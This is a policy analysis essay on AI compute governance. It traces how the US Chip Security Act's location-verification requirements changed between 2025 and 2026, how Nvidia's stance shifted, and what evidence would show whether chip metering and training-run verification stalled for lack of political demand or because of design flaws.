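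Nvidia would have to build these controls and answer for their failures, and it might lose customers over them, so it had a strong reason to exaggerate the costs. It also knew more about those costs than almost anyone else. The timing of Nvidia's objections, and whether the company stood by them when they became inconvenient, help show how much weight each deserves.

The security objection is the most credible because supporters of hardware mechanisms raised it themselves before any company faced a mandate, as CNAS did in January 2024, even though it did not help their case. Complaints about foreign rivals also predate the change of government. Cloud companies made them about customer checks in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia attacked the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office.

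The industry's specific complaints about chip tracking came later. Nvidia published its blog post about three months after the Chip Security Act was introduced. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), which warned of "complex, costly, and unproven security features", came out in March 2026, shortly before the committee vote. The timing is only limited grounds for suspicion, because companies seldom campaign against a requirement nobody has proposed. But these complaints came too late to explain why officials took no steps towards a tracking mandate in 2024.

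Huang later abandoned his argument that there was "no evidence" of anyone smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China. He made it in May 2025, as The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported. Foster was telling Reuters at about the same time that credible reports of smuggling already existed. On 3 December 2026, with Nvidia under investigation over its dealings with Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singapore company, Huang told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). New evidence had appeared by then, but Huang had also gained a political reason to stop denying the problem.

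The claim that tracking might be infeasible has also become hard to defend. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the written testimony for the same hearing, describes Nvidia's location software as a technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". A year earlier, Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. Nvidia has also decided to require some foreign customers to use it, which suggests the company does not expect them to leave in large numbers.

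Chinese officials changed their emphasis too. When senators moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills into the NDAA in July 2026, the Chinese embassy complained of damage to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The quoted statement did not mention backdoors. That is weak evidence of a change of mind, because the embassy was responding to all three bills and only one concerned tracking.

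In his testimony, Huang did not withdraw the objection to kill switches. Nvidia could adopt location software without contradicting its August 2025 post, which accepted user-controlled software but rejected hardwired mechanisms outside users' control.

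## What came back in 2026, and in what form?

When Huang testified in December 2026, Congress was closer than ever to requiring companies to check where exported AI chips are. A House committee had approved the Chip Security Act in March with no votes against, and leaders of both chambers had reportedly agreed to include a group of chip bills in the NDAA, the annual defence bill. This revival lets us test whether legislators would take up the original designs or only narrower ones.

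### From the Super Micro case to the defence bill

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, two days after the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. They were responding to reports that smugglers were taking controlled AI chips to China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a Senate version the same month, according to his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*. It took ten months for the House bill to get a committee vote.

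In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case gave the Chip Security Act "new urgency". On 26 March, a week after the indictment, the House Foreign Affairs Committee sent the bill to the full House. The official U.S. Congress record and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* give the vote as 42–0, although Bloomberg Law described a voice vote.

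The charges were unproven, but a case against the co-founder of a large American supplier was harder to ignore than stories about little-known resellers in Asia. It probably affected the timing of the vote more than the contents of the bill, because legislators had drafted most of the new text the previous summer.

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the NDAA. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored it in the House, offered it as an amendment in late June. In July, as Chow reported, the effort grew to include two other measures aimed at China: the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. By mid-October the full House had passed one version of the NDAA and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two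 versions, which negotiators had to combine. American Compass, a conservative policy group, joined Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation in urging House leaders to keep stronger chip export controls in the final text.

In November, according to Stanciuc, lawmakers put pressure on Huang over reports that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, and on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would make its location software compulsory for some foreign customers. Three days later Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time. His support mattered because the committee handles export controls in the Senate. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling it "a significant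 endorsement".

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), partly relaying Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach three export-control bills, apparently the same three as in July. The best known was the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months.

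None of this was law yet. *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026) set out the combined defence bill on 8 December, but the bill did not yet have a House number and neither chamber had voted on it. The evidence that the bill would include the Chip Security Act consists of reports of a deal among leaders. Such deals can fail, as supporters of the GAIN AI Act learned in the last days of the 2025 negotiations.

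### How the Chip Security Act changed

Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up never became a requirement in the bill. As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. It also ordered Commerce to study stronger measures, including workload verification and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works. Those would include slowing the chip down or switching it off, so the bill kept a weaker form of Foster's idea as a subject for study.

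Most of the concessions came early. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a proposed replacement text dated 15 July, doubled the deadline to a year and let exporters use inspections instead of pings. Six weeks later, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) recast this text as a draft amendment to that year's NDAA. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the next NDAA, kept most of these changes and added others.

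| Provision | May 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report after 210 days and a draft rule after 270 |
| What the check must establish | Where the chip is | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Methods listed | None | Inspections, company certifications, pings, others | The same, with more companies allowed to vouch for their chips |
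| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory | Compulsory | At Commerce's discretion |
| Study of workload verification and of altering smuggled chips | Yes | No | No |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory if Commerce identifies any | At Commerce's discretion |
| Government record of exported chips | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with wider powers to collect the information |
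| Waiver | None | Yes, with 7 days' notice to Congress | Yes, with 30 days' notice and stricter conditions |

Legislators did not publish a reason for each change, so any account of their motives is partly guesswork. But some changes clearly make the requirement easier to meet with existing technology, while others have no technical effect and mainly help particular companies or calm particular critics.

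### Changes that made the bill more workable

The most useful technical change was to accept inspections, because under the original bill exporters might have had no lawful way to sell to data centres that cannot answer pings. Inspections and pings were the two methods that later met all of CSET's criteria.

The 2026 text sets an easier location test. The 2025 versions required exporters to verify where a chip was, which could have led to disputes about chips near a border. The 2026 version requires checking only whether the chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo or to another country that Commerce names. Pings can show that fairly well. But a chip licensed for Malaysia could still pass the test while in Thailand on its way to China.

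Huizenga's 2026 text also deals with false alarms. If Commerce requires reports of failed checks, it must first give companies reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. In the earlier example of a million chips, 27,000 flags were correct and 19,400 were false. Suppose three-quarters of the falsely flagged chips passed after a restart, and none of the diverted ones did. Only 4,850 false flags would remain, and the share of flags that were false would fall from about 42 per cent to 15 per cent. This would help BIS a good deal, because it has few investigators.

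Under the 2025 drafts, Commerce also did not have to require a "hardware-based" location mechanism. That wording was awkward because a software ping still relies on a secret key inside the chip. Under the 2026 version, Commerce does not have to require mechanisms that need "physical changes to hardware". This spares companies a redesign without casting doubt on the method IAPS proposed in 2024. The text describes that method in terms similar to IAPS's, as a ping through a "trusted landmark server".

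Commerce must also explain how the rules would work for buyers in countries whose laws restrict the movement of data, and it may allow different mechanisms in different regions. This partly addresses TechNet's objection about data sovereignty, although foreign governments would still have to trust Commerce to use that flexibility well.

The provision for a government record of chips improved between August 2025 and June 2026. Huizenga's August 2025 draft contained the bracketed note "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" It also required Commerce to report on an assessment up to a year before the assessment was due. By June 2026 the drafters had corrected the dates and widened the duty to supply information. In earlier versions, that duty applied only to companies with an export licence or other authorisation, which may lose track of a chip once somebody resells it. The June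 version applies it to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips, so BIS could follow a chip through several owners.

### Changes that made the bill easier to support

Other edits mostly reduced the burden on companies that could have blocked the bill. The June 2026 text lets a company headquartered in the United States attest that all its chips are accounted for, without an inspector or a ping. The company must show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. This would save large American cloud companies a lot of trouble. The risk is sensible because those companies have little reason to smuggle chips, but CSET rejected similar methods that rely on the owner's own records.

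The drafters then widened this option to include any company that Commerce considers reliable. The condition about secure control mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign company would have to prove. This is worrying because intermediaries in south-east Asia have easily passed for ordinary customers before.

The waiver also looks like a political concession. Under the August 2025 draft, Commerce could suspend the requirements if foreign chips had become a serious problem, but only after trying a foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods that other countries make with American technology. The 2026 text is stricter. Commerce must find that the mechanisms are an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers have not dealt with the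 foreign chips. It must also send Congress a detailed analysis. Chip companies could still lobby for a waiver after the bill passes.

The removal of the two studies is harder to explain on technical grounds. Workload verification was immature in 2025, which was a reason to study it. A study would not have slowed any chip or directly cost Nvidia a sale, though Nvidia and its customers may have feared that it would become a mandate, as the May 2025 bill allowed. The July draft also introduced the language about not requiring kill switches. That draft came about two weeks before the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, so the summons cannot have prompted the language. American industry is the more likely source. The drafters' willingness to drop even research suggests that few of them cared much about learning what exported chips compute.

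Chip factories that don't also design the chips, such as TSMC, won an exemption. Graphics cards for gamers and chips inside the United States are also exempt. The exemption for chips in the United States leaves a gap, because a smuggler could buy a server in Texas that nobody was required to make trackable and ship it abroad without a licence. Nvidia could narrow the gap by putting location software on everything it sells, but the bill would not require that.

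The main requirement also became weaker between March and June 2026. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version required them "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's own report to Congress, so the department could limit the requirement by recommending little.

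### Are the deadlines and inspections too weak?

Rehman, who has no legal training, makes two other criticisms of the March text. One is that inspections need only be "periodic", so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors need surprise visits because an offender may be hiding forbidden equipment. Chip smuggling is slightly different, because the offender has to produce machines that are no longer there. An owner who filled the racks with borrowed or fake servers might fool an inspector who only counted boxes, but would be caught by one who compared serial numbers and had each chip sign a message. Random visits would still be better, but the thoroughness of an inspection matters more than its timing.

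Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long and blames industry pressure for extending them. If the June text became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have until 29 July 2027 to report to Congress, until 27 September to propose a rule, and until the end of 2027 to finish it. The first assessment of possible improvements would be due a year later, and the enhanced mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030, when chips sold in 2026 will be nearly obsolete.

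A year is reasonable for the first rule, though. Nvidia already has software, but BIS would still have to decide how accurate it should be, who may run the servers and what counts as tampering. Even with a year, if BIS proposed the rule on the last permitted day, it would have only 95 days to collect comments, read them and publish a final version. It failed to finish the much simpler rule on developer reporting in the 101 days after comments closed. A 180-day deadline would probably have produced a late or careless rule, so this extension may have been both a favour to industry and an improvement.

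Industry pressure may explain the changes, but they did not win everyone's support. In March 2026, eight months after the drafters began making concessions, the Semiconductor Industry Association still called the bill's mandates potentially infeasible. The changes did make the bill hard for a politician to oppose. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga thanks the Trump administration for technical help and industry for feedback. A few months earlier, the same administration had wanted the GAIN AI Act removed. The Chip Security Act was easier for the administration to accept because it changed how companies monitor exported chips and did not by itself reduce the number they could sell.

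### Nvidia's change of policy

Without waiting for Congress, Nvidia required foreign companies that rent out its chips to use the Fleet Intelligence software. Stanciuc reports that BIS audits will use records from the software, and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The company also created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board.

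This is probably the year's best evidence for the lost-demand explanation. In December 2025 Nvidia planned to make the software optional. Less than a year later, the day before Huang appeared before Congress, it made the software compulsory for a large group of customers. Political pressure had grown enormously in between. The product had also improved and customers were using it, so Nvidia had less reason to worry about technical failures, but nothing in the public record suggests a breakthrough that would explain the change.

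Nvidia may also have wanted to act before the law required it to. If BIS accepts Fleet Intelligence as a valid mechanism under the Chip Security Act, Nvidia will have designed much of the standard it has to meet. A company expecting regulation would prefer that to a system run by someone independent. CSET wanted a third party to run the servers for this reason, and a compliance officer who reports partly to the board is only a modest substitute.

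The new policy covers only companies that rent out chips, not those that use the chips themselves. C4ADS traced some restricted chips to China through university purchases, which the policy would apparently not have caught. Nvidia can refuse to supply a customer that breaks the rules, but it cannot impose a fine or seize a server. Nvidia also makes only its own chips trackable, so a smuggler could switch to AMD chips.

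Even so, this was a sharp change for a company that had opposed tighter controls. Nvidia also endorsed efforts in Congress to strengthen the legal basis for the remote access rule, and said Congress and the administration should decide which chips it could sell to countries of concern. That position may be sincere, but it also helps Nvidia, which is under investigation, by shifting responsibility for unpopular sales to the government.

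### What did not come back

On-chip metering did not return. None of the three bills in the defence package appears to require a chip to count its operations or stop working when its licence expires, and Foster's planned bill on operating licences is not part of that package.

No full chip registry returned either. The Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record each exported chip's location and current user. That is much closer to a registry than anything Congress had previously considered, but the record would leave out every chip inside the United States, where most leading American developers train their models. A regulator therefore could not use it to work out who was capable of building a dangerous model.

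Training-run verification fared worst in 2026. Its only place in the May 2025 bill was a study of workload verification, which no later draft restored. The 2026 chip measures also did not revive the duty on American developers to report large training runs.

These omissions are consistent with what the supporters said they wanted. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said the Chip Security Act was "about winning the AI Arms Race" and keeping chips away from the Chinese military. John Moolenaar praised it for protecting American jobs and denying computing power to adversaries. The only study of AI use required by the June text covers the branch of China's armed forces that operates its missiles. Nobody in the committee's announcement argued that Congress needed to know what American companies were training. The researchers of 2023 and 2024 had wanted compute governance both to limit China's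 access to computing power and to monitor AI training at home, but only the first purpose won a majority.

### Readiness and purpose

Dividing the proposals by how ready they were and what they were for is more informative than simply comparing old and new texts. That comparison would favour the design-flaw explanation, because the bill that advanced in 2026 was narrower than the one introduced in 2025.

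| | Useful against diversion to China | Useful mainly for overseeing AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ready or nearly ready | Location checks and inspections returned; a record of exported chips returned as an optional power | Reporting by American developers did not return in these measures |
| Not ready | On-chip licences did not return | Training-run verification did not return |

Developer reporting's failure to return is hard to explain by design flaws, because it was cheap and BIS had already tried it. Being ready to use was not enough to bring it back, since politicians who wanted to stop smuggling did not need it.

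The lost-demand explanation doesn't easily account for the absence of on-chip licences from the package. Congress badly wanted a defence against smugglers in 2026, and a chip that stops working without a valid licence would be an excellent one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the technology was also unproven, Nvidia opposed it, and foreign buyers would have hated it. Most of these obstacles are drawbacks of the design, but Nvidia's influence over Congress is partly a matter of political demand.

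The evidence from location checks somewhat favours the lost-demand explanation. The 2026 text uses essentially the same ping method as in 2024 and adds alternatives to it. But demand for location checks never clearly disappeared in 2025, so 2026 shows what happened when existing demand grew. This tests the explanation less directly than a revival from nothing would.

The drafters made most of their concessions in the summer of 2025, before the Super Micro indictment and well before the November reports about Nvidia, so the narrower bill was not simply what Congress chose after a scandal. But legislators could have restored the 180-day deadline or the studies in 2026, when the bill had unanimous support in committee, and they loosened it further instead. Either they thought the concessions were sensible or they feared losing unanimous support without them.

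This experiment also covers only the United States. Europe had no comparable smuggling scandal, so its inaction in 2026 would be little evidence about the designs. The indictment and the November reports gave Congress a reason to worry about where chips go, so its response is a test of location checks and export controls. Because Congress had no particular reason to ask how many operations went into training an American model, the failure of training-run verification to return is poor evidence of how Congress would treat it after a different kind of scandal.

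## What does each explanation predict about further revival?

If compute governance stalled because political demand fell, renewed demand should lead governments to adopt it quickly, in forms close to the 2023 and 2024 designs. If it stalled because of design flaws, renewed demand should lead governments to adopt only the mature parts, in weaker forms, followed by missed deadlines, waivers and evasion.

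These predictions apply only to measures that somebody wants. If no government asks for on-chip metering in 2027, its absence at the end of the year won't show whether chip companies could have built it.

Some events are likely under either explanation, so they are weak evidence for either one. Suppose someone thinks the two explanations are equally probable, and gives Congress a 90 per cent chance of requiring location checks if lost demand was the cause and an 80 per cent chance if design flaws were. If the law passes, their confidence in lost demand should rise only from 50 to 53 per cent. Suppose they also give a 60 per cent chance of a finished rule under which most exporters use pings if lost demand was the cause, and a 30 per cent chance if design flaws were. That outcome should raise their confidence in lost demand from 50 to 67 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate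 why the years after a law passes are more informative than the vote.

### The predictions and their dates

The dates for location verification and the registry assume that the Chip Security Act becomes law on 31 December 2026 with the deadlines in Huizenga's June text. Negotiators may have changed those deadlines.

| Measure | If lost demand was the cause | If design flaws were the cause | Sign to look for | Date |
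|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification, first rule | BIS finishes on time and most exporters use pings | The rule is late, or most exporters avoid pings | The final rule and the methods companies choose | 31 December 2027 |
| Location verification, later rules | Commerce strengthens the checks | Commerce grants waivers or finds the checks cheap to defeat | Commerce's first review of possible improvements | 31 December 2028 |
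| Cloud customer checks, comments | Companies object mainly to lost business, and BIS keeps its threshold | Operators show that they can't apply the rule, and BIS adds exemptions | Public comments on the remote access rule | 19 January 2027 |
| Cloud customer checks, enforcement | Most affected operators apply, and BIS penalises the rest | BIS extends the deadline, or customers move to shell companies | Licence decisions and new blacklistings | 17 February 2027 |
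| Chip registry | BIS keeps a record of every exported chip | BIS leaves the records with companies, or its own record goes out of date | A duty to supply ownership data in the final rule | 31 December 2027 |
| On-chip metering | A funded team builds a prototype that survives attack | Prototypes are late, or testers break them | A public test of a working prototype | July 2028 to January 2031, if work starts in January 2027 |
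| Training-run verification | An agreement requires it and funded researchers produce a method | Any agreement relies on inspections and interviews instead | The verification terms of any UN framework | 23 November 2027 |

Several of these measures face an earlier deadline, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. If negotiators leave the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The same applies to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House sent to the Senate in January 2026. The defence bill can include measures on unrelated subjects, since the one Rogers set out on 8 December also includes acts on forests and water projects. If negotiators removed the chip provisions at the last minute, as they removed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, we would learn something about lobbying but little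 about pings.

### How to interpret a weak or late location rule

A loose first rule would fit both explanations, because even officials who strongly want location checks might follow CSET's advice to start flexibly. The U.S. House of Representatives had already allowed for such a rule in its July 2025 draft, which changed "outfitted with" security mechanisms to "secured by" them. The new wording suits an inspection better than a feature inside the chip.

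Exporters' choice of method will be more informative, but only where the alternatives are also demanding. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls pings the toughest of the bill's options. If a company can instead sign a statement that its chips are accounted for, most will do so however well pings work. Since Commerce could vary the requirement by region, a good test is whether it requires pings in the countries where it sees the most smuggling, and what happens if it does.

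The first requirement can use only techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect. This favours software Nvidia already has over anything engineers might invent in 2027, so a modest rule at the end of that year would partly reflect the wording of the law.

A late rule would be harder to interpret, because BIS is short of staff and likely to run late anyway. The report that Commerce would owe Congress by 29 July 2027 should help distinguish the two explanations. If the report recommends a tested method and officials then leave the rule unfinished, weak demand is the better explanation. If Commerce cannot find a method it trusts, the design is at fault. Outsiders could do little to hurry the department, because the June text applies a part of the 2018 export-control law that rules out the usual court review.

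The same text would require Commerce to estimate, in its first review of possible improvements, how much it costs to get around the protections on a large scale. A smuggler would hardly notice paying $500 to fake the location of a $50,000 chip, but if it cost $20,000, many shipments would probably no longer be worth the risk. The estimate would be unusually good evidence, but Commerce could put it in a classified annex.

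### What the remote access deadlines can reveal

Almost every company affected by the November rule has a reason to call it expensive, so the number of hostile comments will mean little. A comment with a worked example would be much more useful. An operator might show, for instance, that the rule treats two sites as linked even though they only share backups and could not train a model together. The rule is already in force, so BIS faces little pressure to answer quickly.

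The licence deadline will test enforcement. Because BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, outsiders will have to rely on company statements, testimony to Congress and new blacklistings. A wave of blacklistings in spring 2027 would fit both explanations, since it would show that customers were evading the rule and that BIS was willing to pursue them. The number of Chinese-owned customers still renting above the threshold a year later would be a better measure, if anyone can obtain it.

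If the lost-demand explanation is right, stronger demand should eventually produce something closer to Egan and Heim's plan, with identity checks on the largest customers of any nationality, in the United States and abroad. The November rule does not require such checks. If Congress becomes seriously worried about what American developers are training and still does not extend the checks, the lost-demand explanation will look much weaker for this measure.

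### When could on-chip meters be in wide use?

If chip companies began serious work on metering in January 2027, they would finish a design between July 2028 and January 2031 by the CNAS estimates, with wide deployment four years later, between mid-2032 and early 2035. Petrie and Aarne's separate estimate ranges from autumn 2030 to late 2034.

Models will also change while engineers work. Ansari notes that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. Eleven more doublings by mid-2032 would multiply it by about 2,000. Growth may well slow before then because chips and electricity are expensive, but a limit fixed in hardware in 2028 could still be useless by the time most chips had it. Designers would need to let regulators change the limit after manufacture.

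If political demand is brief, a long project may lose support before it is finished. Suppose support has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year. It would have an 80 per cent chance of lasting through a one-year rulemaking, but only a 29 per cent chance of lasting through the fastest metering schedule, which takes five and a half years, and a 17 per cent chance for the slowest, which takes eight. Those schedules span one and two presidential elections respectively.

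Support doesn't have to last for the entire period, because a published design or a tested prototype would shorten the next attempt even if a new government cancelled the programme. If demand lasts only a year or two, a multi-year contract to build and attack a prototype would therefore achieve more than a law requiring meters by a date that no chip company can meet.

The spread of chipmaking is a more permanent problem. Ansari argues that a few firms may control the chip supply for about as long as it would take to develop and spread the metering technology. After that, a country with its own advanced factories could make chips without meters. Even a small share of the world's chips would matter. One per cent of current AI computing is about 150,000 H100s, nearly four times the number needed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a month at full speed.

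Meters on American chips would still help to enforce American law. But an international limit on training would need the new chipmaking countries to agree, which gets harder as their number grows. If meters take until 2035, diplomats may have to persuade those countries before the hardware is ready.

### Who might demand training-run verification?

The United Nations is one possible source of demand. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, on 23 November. "Independent oversight" could range from a committee that reads company reports to inspectors inside data centres, and the term does not specify how to verify training.

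The proposed American ban on superintelligence would create a different kind of demand. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. None of these provisions is a verification method, so the new department would probably have to choose one.

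A ban based on traits would need tests of finished models as well as records of how developers trained them. Scher and Thiergart suggest running such tests in a protected part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's secrets from the other. The inspector would also need proof that the tested model was the one the developer used. Scher and Thiergart expect minimal versions soon, but doubt that existing chips could resist a well-funded state.

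In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Counting operations would do little to show whether a developer had broken that ban, because the same computation could support research by people or by an AI system. Investigators would need laboratory records and testimony from staff.

Researchers have drafted more specific agreements. Ansari lists several, including a treaty with mutual verification and a global "pause button" that uses limits on operations, offline licences and chip registries. All of them depend on technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough, and no government is ready to adopt these agreements. The political proposals have some support but no method for carrying them out.

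If demand arrived suddenly, governments would have to use what was available. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years, but even that version might not be ready until late 2028, about a year after Guterres's deadline. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host country let them in.

Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate with the outside world. They give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow external connection, which could answer users' questions but not take part in a large training run. If the external link carried 10 megabits a second, sending 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes each, would use about a third of its capacity. But sending one full set of updates for a model with 100 billion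 parameters, at two bytes per parameter, would take about 44 hours. A normal large training run exchanges updates far more often.

This needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the customer's code. It needs physical monitoring, though, because an owner could otherwise connect another cable. Developers are learning to train with much less communication, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit over time. As a temporary measure, it is more promising than waiting for a secure way to check training records.

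### The test-ban precedent

Scientists have previously worked on verification through long periods without a political agreement. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could detect underground nuclear tests by sharing seismic data. American, British and Soviet negotiators began discussing a complete test ban the following year, but the talks broke off in 1980. Negotiations on a worldwide treaty did not begin until January 1994.

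The scientists kept working. In 1984, stations in 37 countries practised exchanging basic measurements, such as when seismic waves arrived. A second trial in 1991 used fuller recordings of the ground's movement. A third trial, in full operation from January 1995, ran a prototype of the worldwide system with a data centre in Virginia. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, 32 months after negotiations began. Its monitoring network, which built on the third trial, later detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

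The end of the Cold War did far more than the experts to make the treaty possible. Nearly three decades after it opened for signature, the treaty had still not entered into force, because the United States, China and several other necessary countries had not ratified it. But when governments wanted to negotiate, they had a partly tested system and scientists from rival countries who had worked together for years. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that good verification can catalyze agreements.

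The most applicable part of the precedent is how the work was organised. A standing technical group with official members from the United States, China and other countries could test verification methods on small models that their owners had declared. The members' governments would not need to agree first on whether to limit AI, just as the seismologists' governments had not agreed to stop nuclear testing.

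The comparison with nuclear testing fits the technical problem less well. Instruments in other countries can record the waves from an underground explosion, but a training run sends out nothing comparable. Explosions also shook the ground in much the same way in 1996 as in 1976, while AI developers change their training methods every year. The growth of reinforcement learning has already complicated Shavit's plan to check training records.

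The two cases also differ in funding. The US government had paid heavily for seismic research since about 1960, and earthquake researchers could use many of the same instruments. Training-run verification has no comparable group of other users, so a government or philanthropist would probably have to fund it for its own sake. There may also be much less than twenty years to develop it. The seismic example is therefore a reason to start early and run realistic trials, but it gives little reason to expect that slow, steady work will be enough.

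### Should funders pay for advocacy or engineering?

If lost demand was the main cause, the most useful work is advocacy and drafting legal text that officials can adopt quickly. Advocates would prepare a narrow rule for large cloud customers, update BIS's abandoned draft on developer reporting, and build support in Congress before the next scandal. Perfecting a chip for years would be wasteful if existing designs were good enough.

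If design flaws were the main cause, advocacy could do harm by producing a mandate before the technology was ready. An early failure would give opponents a good example to cite for years, as the Clipper chip has. In that case, funders should pay engineers to build prototypes and other teams to try to break them.

The balance between the two explanations also depends on the measure. For location checks, a public trial would be more useful than another paper design. With 1,000 chips whose locations were reported truthfully, researchers could measure a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent to within about one percentage point. If testers tried to disguise the location of another 100 chips and the system caught 90, researchers would know its detection rate to within about six percentage points. The chips should be spread across many data centres, because a network fault tends to affect an entire site.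 A large cloud company could host such a trial without waiting for a law.

A trial that finished by spring 2027 could influence the July report. Under the June text, Commerce would begin its assessment on the day the law took effect and would have to consult security experts and academics.

The next step for the registry is mostly advocacy. Rehman argues that the optional record of exported chips should be compulsory because it could help verify a later treaty. This is a good argument for starting early, because sales that nobody recorded in 2027 would be very hard to reconstruct in 2032.

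Metering and training-run verification need engineering work before rules can rely on them. Scher and Thiergart list FlexHEG, data centres that rival countries can trust, and the tracking of existing chips among the projects that must start early. Once a method works, lawyers can draft a rule in months, but developing a secure chip takes longer even if Congress suddenly asks for one.

There is a strong case for funding work on both political demand and design, because adoption requires demand and a workable design at the same time. Suppose each has an independent 30 per cent chance of being present at the right moment, so the chance of having both is 9 per cent. If a funder can add 30 percentage points in total, putting them all into either one raises the joint chance to 18 per cent, while splitting them equally raises it to just over 20 per cent. The gain from splitting is small in this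 example, but splitting also protects a funder who has misjudged which of the two is missing.

Technical and political work can also support each other. Advocates can show legislators the results of successful trials instead of a promise, and engineers have a clear target when a legislator asks for a specific measure. Funders should still keep the two kinds of work partly separate, because a team that campaigns for a mandate has a reason to understate the weaknesses it finds.
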